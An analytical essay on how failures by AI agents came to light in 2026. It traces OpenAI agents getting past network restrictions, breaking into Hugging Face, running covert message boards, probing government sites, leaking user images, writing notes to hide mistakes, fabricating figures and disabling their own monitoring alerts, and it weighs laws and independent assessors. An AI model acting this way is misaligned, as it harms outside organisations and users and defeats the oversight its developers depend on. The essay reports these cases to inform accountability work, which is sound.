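The Replit, PocketOS, Kiro and PixelLeak failures became known because they did visible damage, left public traces or had a witness with a reason to speak. Failures without any of these seldom become known, and this selection effect skews the known cases toward failures that have at least one.

Suppose company agents cause 1,000 failures in a year. Of these, 100 are deletions and outages, each with a 20% chance of becoming public. The other 900 are quiet errors, such as a wrong payment or a private file shown to the wrong employee, each with a 0.1% chance of becoming public. On average, the public would hear about 20 deletions and outages and about one quiet error. Anyone who relied on those reports would conclude that deletions and outages make up about 95% of failures, when they make up 10%.

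The reports also would not show how many failures occurred. Twenty known cases could mean 40 failures if half become public, or 2,000 if only 1% do.

Larger collections have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, which may bias its count, but even a neutral count would not give a failure rate without the total number of tasks. Still, 188 cases make it hard to dismiss the Replit and PocketOS incidents as freak events.

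Outsiders' access also seems to affect which other kinds of incidents become known. The Index found security incidents or reported concerns for eight agents, including two of the five browser agents and three of the 13 enterprise platforms. Browser agents may be less secure because they read pages written by strangers. Their problems may also be easier to find, because security researchers can download a browser and attack it themselves, which they cannot do with a bank's private workflow. With numbers this small, the difference could also be chance.

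Changes over time in the number of reported failures are also hard to interpret. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news coverage. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is dated February 20, 2026, when the press was covering the story, although the outage happened in December. A rise in such entries could mean that agents are failing more often, but it could also mean that companies are using more agents, security firms are searching harder, or newspapers are more interested.

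The monitor's AI-written summary also describes Kiro as having made "unauthorized changes", but The Decoder reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes. Researchers who used such summaries to count unauthorized actions would be treating a disputed description as fact.

Hidden failures may still be rare despite the selection effect, because companies might be catching most errors before they do any harm. The public cases would then be a sizeable share of a small total. The claim that serious failures surface anyway is most believable when the damage is sudden, obvious and affects many customers. For example, it would be hard to hide the loss of a finished television season weeks before broadcast, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

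Serious harm can also build up slowly. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent keeps splitting large orders to avoid approval, the parts still arrive, the suppliers still get paid and no customer complains. Over two years, the company could lose more money than PocketOS lost in nine seconds, without an outage that would draw journalists' attention.

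## What models did inside laboratories in 2026 and who noticed

AI developers run their own models in three settings closed to the public. Employees use them for real work. Developers also test them in evaluations, sometimes with safeguards switched off to find out how much the models can do. In training runs, the models attempt large numbers of tasks, and software adjusts their weights according to the results.

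Press accounts in 2026 often failed to distinguish between models in training, under evaluation and in internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, for example, treated two OpenAI incidents in July as cases of an internally deployed model going rogue, although one, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation. The difference matters because a model under evaluation may lack the safeguards on the versions that staff and customers use, so its behavior is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A model in training is also unfinished, and its developer may correct a fault before anyone relies on it. If an agent breaks into a website, though, the damage to the site's owner is the same in all three settings.

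Most of the model behavior that outsiders learned about in 2026 came from models in training or under test. The researchers who warned about internal deployment in 2025 had mainly been thinking of models doing real work.

### The long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone on one problem for very long periods. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that the same model had repeatedly acted against its instructions or gotten around its restrictions.

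The best-known failure happened in an evaluation, though OpenAI presented it as a lesson from internal use. The model was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the benchmark's rules, under which entrants post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it offline, then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when they ran into these restrictions.

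OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. People outside OpenAI therefore used and credited the model's work before they could have known that the model had disobeyed an instruction by posting it.

In another task, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. It told the user that it was working around a security check.

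OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company said that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss such behavior. It paused staff access until it had better safeguards.

The new safeguards still missed some misbehavior that OpenAI judged to be low-severity, but it gave examples that let outsiders judge for themselves. In one, without good reason, the model connected to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried to connect to colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. By luck, the command timed out before it ran and did no damage.

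The pause is good evidence that a developer can catch and contain a model's bad behavior when it limits access and watches closely. OpenAI was slower to tell the public. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the behavior at least ten weeks after the GitHub post, and two months after celebrating the model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, including material that developers use in tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's August 26 technical report begins its account two months before the break-in, in training runs.

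On May 8, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required online files. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task effectively impossible. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note asking whether another agent had the file it needed. It left the note in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access.

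OpenAI had further chances to step in. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. After discovering that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, staff took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders handling incidents did not understand why the message board mattered, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warning signs.

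Agents were back on the internet the next day. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 16, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, The Record reported.

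OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents attacking the company's research systems. The attacks at first seemed unrelated, but staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

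OpenAI had the agents' records and several alerts, and it could have switched the agents off, but it didn't connect the agents to the break-in until a week after the attack ended. The victim noticed the attack first, even though it had no access to the models.

Someone testing ChatGPT could have learned very little about the attack. Most of it came from agents running on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company did not intend to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, but without the commercial version's safeguards. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the conduct. If so, the break-in is weak evidence that those products are dangerous, but it also means that OpenAI monitored these agents less closely than it monitors its customers' agents.

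Training, evaluation and staff use also affect one another. The research model trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In July, after OpenAI closed the board, agents running on this model found a new way to leave messages for each other. This does not prove they learned the habit in training, but a fault in one setting could plausibly spread to another through training.

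### What outsiders pieced together

Mint reports that in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had also compromised two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May 13 and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way into the servers, but found no evidence that they succeeded.

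OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its technical report describes an agent in training that day using a credential it had found online to look for a protein file, but the researchers said the activity went further than that. Neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack.

Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this behavior in May. He may be right, but an OpenAI team did notice forbidden internet access later that month, and the breach still happened. Preventing it also required someone to recognize what the behavior meant and stop the agents.

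Other traces were much more conspicuous. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI's agents had used the wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

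OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published their findings on September 4, according to CTech. The company explained that it had considered the episode similar to misbehavior it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In a separate case involving the software package site RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees realized their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity.

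Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models, searched a different public record, the scan reports published by urlquery.net. Agents had sent many of their requests through this free service, which scans web pages for security problems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The earliest clear case, in which an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, was on March 6, two months before the first event in OpenAI's chronology.

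On three occasions, agents that could not get data normally tried to hack the site that held it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) stresses that their tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. The attempts were small. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* counts seven probes at the University of New Mexico's digital library and 12 at Data USA, which publishes government data. Transluce saw no sign that any of them worked. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents bypassed anti-bot controls but obtained only a public file.

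Tracing these requests to a particular company took more work. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website through a Portuguese web archive. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, noticed that the requests matched a question in a published Google test of web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counselors per student who had reportedly suffered race-related harassment. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes needed to answer the question.

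Outsiders worked out from these records alone the agents' probable task and owner, and that someone was probably grading the answers. They could not tell why the agents went from strange inputs to a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt within 40 seconds, because they did not have the agents' instructions and reasoning.

In the same report, Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute some agents to OpenAI, even though they behaved much like the others. These agents were looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 and made 899 requests to the national archives, 13 of which were attacks.

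Three days after the first report, *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (H-J, 2026) used data published by Transluce to trace about 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade statistics site. Of 54 internet addresses behind related activity on another wiki, 45 had also edited the German wiki, where OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. This overlap is better evidence of the agents' origin than the names they gave their pages, such as "CHATGPTTEST1", because any agent or person could write that.

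This is similar to crowd probing because one person publishes a finding and others check and extend it. But these researchers read records of what agents had already done and did not need to get a model to do it again.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI found the most serious Australian case in its own review. On June 18, a model in training was doing medical research online when it opened public and non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. Mint reports that the portal holds no individual medical records and that the government said the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised.

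OpenAI discovered the access in August and reported it on September 10 by emailing a general government inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on September 23, 97 days after it happened, and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's way of disclosing it was unacceptable.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the access, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The public found out 13 days after that. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first of these delays.

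On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reports that the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. OpenAI had persuaded the hosts to remove most of the images. It would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

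The agents had posted the images at unlisted links, so outsiders were unlikely to find them. The leaked images came from ChatGPT users, who could not have found out through the chatbot that an agent elsewhere was handling their pictures.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published six reports of misbehavior in training or evaluation, the first under its new framework for disclosing such cases. Some of the misbehavior left no evidence that an outsider could find. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes each case.

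| What the models did | What an outsider might have found |
|---|---|
| An unreleased version of Astra wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints and not be subservient, 27 times in one training run | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training, wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes or misbehavior from the person overseeing it | Nothing |
| A model used exposed credentials without authorization, failed to find earnings figures for a California county, and made them up | Perhaps the use of the credentials |
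| A model that had to cite a web page uploaded a file of its own and cited that | The file |
| Agents used OpenAI's internal software store as a message board | Nothing |
| Agents whose instructions limited them to local files shared those files on public websites | The files |

The notes about hiding mistakes are the most relevant to whether people can trust a developer's monitoring. One contained the instruction "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI said this happened "many" times but gave no number. The other notes sound more alarming, but their wording resembles the jailbreaks that people post online, and the model may have reproduced that kind of text without any lasting aim of its own. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, described 27 occurrences as relatively infrequent but still worth investigating.

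The fabricated citations had gone on for a long time. OpenAI's earliest example was from October 2025, 11 months before the disclosure.

### How large the problem was

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Mint reported that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months.

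The number of notices is a poor measure of the number of serious incidents, because a group of agents can visit many websites during a single task. One person told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The company still calls the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case it has found, and said its models had affected other parties "in less significant ways."

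Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* separates three American cases that headlines tended to combine. Agents read public information on websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. At the Census Bureau, they used credentials they had found online, though the data they got was already public. They also tried to hack the Education Department's website but failed.

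OpenAI has an interest in calling its incidents minor, but outside evidence mostly supports that description in the cases outsiders could check. Cable and colleagues found no instance in their data of agents obtaining nonpublic information. The Medicare files are an exception, and outsiders knew about them only because OpenAI reported them.

OpenAI also decided how widely to search. Reuters reported that the company's lawyers had discouraged the people investigating the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denied this.

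The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all searched for similar behavior by their agents after the Hugging Face breach and said they had found it. Anthropic's cases included the three break-ins it disclosed in July and the fourth its staff found in August. In April, Anthropic had also disclosed that an early version of Mythos escaped from a closed test environment and emailed a researcher, but Fortune (2026) notes that the model had been instructed to try to escape. The incident therefore showed that the model was capable of escaping, but it was not a case of disobedience.

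In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal coding tasks for staff weakened or turned off alerts from the system that monitors them for misbehavior (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the models were already available to the public. Customers, however, would not have had OpenAI's monitoring system for a model to weaken.

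### How long the public waited

The table counts days from the first known day of each event until the public learned of it.

| Event and setting | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post (evaluation) | By about May 11 | Soon afterward | July 20, after at least 70 days | OpenAI |
| Probing through Hugging Face accounts (training) | May 13 | By August 26 | August 26 in part, after 105 days; more in September | OpenAI, then Wiedermann-Moeller |
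| Takeover of the German wiki (training or evaluation) | May 24 to June 22 | Weeks before the public | September 4, after 103 days | OpenAI, and separately the Nightingale Collective |
| Attempt on the Education Department's site (probably a graded task) | June 17 | Unknown | September 25, after 100 days | Transluce |
| Access to the Medicare portal (training) | June 18 | August | September 23, after 97 days | OpenAI |
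| Activity at the Australian health institute (unknown) | June 20 to 21 | Unknown | September 23, after 95 days | Transluce |
| Hugging Face break-in (evaluation) | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 16, after 5 days; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Leak of 53 user images (training and testing) | Undisclosed | Unknown | September 25 | OpenAI |
| Weakened monitoring (staff use) | October 3 and 6 | By October 20 | October 20, after 17 and 14 days | OpenAI |

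Hugging Face told the public within days because it was monitoring its own systems and did not need OpenAI's permission to speak. Most of the other organizations suffered little or no visible damage, so they had less reason to notice. The two October cases also became public fairly quickly, after OpenAI had promised to disclose more, but they are too few to show that OpenAI has become consistently faster at disclosing.

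These delays probably make discovery look faster than it is. An event from May that nobody has found yet is missing from the table, and if someone finds it next year, its delay will be longer than any listed there.

### What public traces can and cannot reveal

These discoveries complicate all three views of hidden AI use. Kwon and Casper wrote that internal deployment "generates no such signals", yet OpenAI's internal agents left tens of thousands of public traces, and people with no access to the models found them. (Most of these agents were in training or under test, so they fall outside Kwon and Casper's subject if one reads them strictly, but the public could not see those settings either.)

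The researchers made these discoveries using edit histories, access logs and scan reports, not by talking to ChatGPT. Those records would have been just as useful if OpenAI had never released a chatbot, so the discoveries give little support to the view that public use reveals most of what matters.

People who would rely on operators also have to explain why the company with the best records was sometimes the last to understand what its agents had done. OpenAI learned from outsiders that its agents were behind the RubyGems activity. It knew about the wiki, but someone else told the public.

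Outsiders can trace an agent only if it leaves the developer's systems and uses a service that keeps public records. On June 14, agents used a disposable email address to try to register an account with the scanning service, according to Help Net Security. Account holders can keep their scans private, so Transluce could not rule out successful attacks that it never saw.

Outsiders also cannot trace conduct that stays on a developer's own machines. A model that tampered with its successor's training, as Apollo Research feared, might never send a request to an outside website. The public traces come mostly from agents that were too persistent in looking up facts, and they are little help in judging how likely such sabotage is.

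Where traces exist, outsiders have become much quicker at finding them. Transluce published the March 6 case 201 days after it happened. On October 14, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) described a large group of agents that had started work on Tencent's cloud platform only 16 days earlier, answering everyday questions about places in China. The researchers were able to question the agents. Some identified themselves as Claude, probably by mistake, so the researchers relied on technical details of the systems where the agents ran, which were consistent with those of Tencent's Hunyuan models.

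Volunteers working with Transluce have also traced activity by other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs, though the volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded. In another case, agents appeared to be searching historical newspapers in five archives, but the volunteers could not identify the model or who was running it.

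## What laws and outside assessors can reveal about internal use

When a model leaves no public traces, outsiders can learn what it did only if its developer tells them or gives someone access to check. Laws can require some of this disclosure and access. By 2026, California and the European Union had rules that touch on internal use, and that autumn OpenAI and Anthropic both promised outside assessors much closer access.

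### What the laws require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical text on internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the reports that companies must publish before deploying a new model don't cover models used only inside the company.

Separate provisions cover internal use, and Kwon and Casper go through them section by section. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal risk.

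| Law | What brings internal use under it | What the regulator receives | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer; "extensive" use also calls for a review | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | A state adviser reads them, but nobody independently verifies them |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The same, plus a registration that the developer renews every two years | Nobody independently verifies the summaries |
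| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably, putting a system into service for the company's own use | A high-level description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents | Largely the company, which judges when a change needs a new assessment |

Californians can read the framework but not the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after companies fought it, Transformer reports. The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI science adviser reviews them. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said of the filings, "We just don't know." The law lets a company replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" and sets no minimum standard for what a summary contains.

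New York's rules could become stricter, because its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which might specify what the summaries must include. Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. From January 2028, SB 315 will require outside auditors to examine whether developers follow their own safety plans. The auditors won't judge whether a plan is good, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it.

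The European position takes more working out. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act roughly as follows:

1. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. It exempts research, testing and development, but only before a system goes into service.
3. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Using a model to speed up work on commercial models should not qualify.
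4. The rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

On this reading, a coding agent that a laboratory builds for its own engineers falls under the Act, although Kwon and Casper say that important boundaries remain untested. They also say that European regulators get only a high-level framework for purely internal systems, because developers must submit a detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the developer would seem to have to submit the detailed report too.

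### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators who do not know which models exist. Events that year illustrate all three.

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. A company could measure it by hours, by the number of employees who use the model or by how much they rely on its output, and each measure could give a different answer. The word "use" was a more awkward problem in 2026, because most of OpenAI's known incidents happened in training or evaluation, and a company could argue that a model in training is not yet in use. The EU's Code is broader, because companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development.

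The second gap comes from timing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with new training, tools and connections to other systems. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company never had to tell anyone because it judged each change too small to matter.

The first event in OpenAI's chronology of the Hugging Face attack by its agents was on May 8, and the attack ended 66 days later, on July 13. A company that reports every three months could file one summary before such a series of events began and the next after it ended.

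The EU's Code ties new assessments to changes in a model, such as access to more tools, which should catch more than assessing on a fixed schedule would. But the developer still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" the earlier safety argument.

New York's registration will show the state which developers to watch but not which models they run internally. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Officials would first need to know whom to ask, and Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without giving officials a reason to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a system that breaks the rules also applies only once the system leaves the developer's custody.

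Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and to update them monthly on any investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. Even with an anonymous channel, an employee has to recognize the problem and accept some career risk.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have counted

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But OpenAI may not have had to report that its agents had broken into another company. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, wrote that the breach "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" under the California, New York or Illinois laws.

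The reason lies in how much harm the definition demands. As enacted, SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

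Nobody reported any injuries at Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. A regulator could try to argue that they did, because they got around restrictions and left each other messages on a board nobody had approved. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers and that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, though a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to do that.

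The European wording looks easier to meet. The Code requires companies to report "serious cybersecurity breaches" even when the model involved is never released.

OpenAI now has a lower threshold for disclosure than the state laws. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The six cases it published that day included private notes that no outsider could have found, and probably none of the six would have met the state definition. But OpenAI can change or abandon the framework, and readers can't tell which cases are missing from its disclosures.

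### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On September 12, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced assessment agreements with four organizations. It said the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement that several AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

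| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results, flagged behavior and approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and the monitoring records for that run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement |
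| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analyzing what happens inside the model | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

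Much of this detail comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog, thezvi, quotes the announcements at length. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect model release decisions.

Apollo's work is the closest to the question of what models do out of public sight. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
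2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way toward subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim already looks doubtful. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing coding tasks for its staff had weakened or turned off alerts from the system that monitors the agents. Apollo might decide that this was clumsy work rather than subversion, or the models involved might fall outside its assessment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

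Tests can only partly support the second claim. If Apollo ran 3,000 independent trials and saw no subversion, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000 under those conditions, but a million internal tasks could still contain hundreds of cases.

To support the fourth claim, Apollo will need to show that monitors would both read and understand a model's reasoning. Anthropic's monitors missed one of its incidents because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the episode was a simulation.

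### Who may talk, and what Apollo may publish

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not merely because the material is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

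Tighter rules govern what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

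OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer would therefore find it hard to report a problem quietly to Apollo.

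Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale group that traced OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise".

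Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a basic job for an auditor.

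Some of these critics have reasons to dislike OpenAI. It fired three of them, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing it. But their main factual complaints are based on the published terms, which anyone can read, so the argument doesn't depend much on their motives.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

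Even a small outside team with restricted access can find problems a company has missed. From July 21 to August 11, METR and the safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and they found several new vulnerabilities. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified that OpenAI's fixes worked.

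The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days on site. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the large amount of material, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. METR (2026) also says that the scope of the work did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report on the attack. Readers who saw both reports could easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

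Apollo's four months and its right to explain redactions improve on that. I think the critics are still right that this is not employee-like access, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without checking a list first.

### What Anthropic has done

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. METR's terms are looser than Apollo's at OpenAI.

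| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Systems | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Material relevant to the four claims |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
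| Permission to publish | Not needed | Not needed for conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the evidence |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only organization in the top tier of a three-tier system for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Calling the work of every tier "independent evaluation" hides a large difference in what the public can expect to learn from each.

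Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet it will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

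An earlier agreement between METR and Anthropic shows how much information an outside assessor can add and a company can remove. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to benchmark results for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and interviews with staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, an estimate it also considered very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a lower estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, so someone with access only to the public models would have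 underestimated the change.

The access also helped METR assess insiders' views of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the whole company as much.

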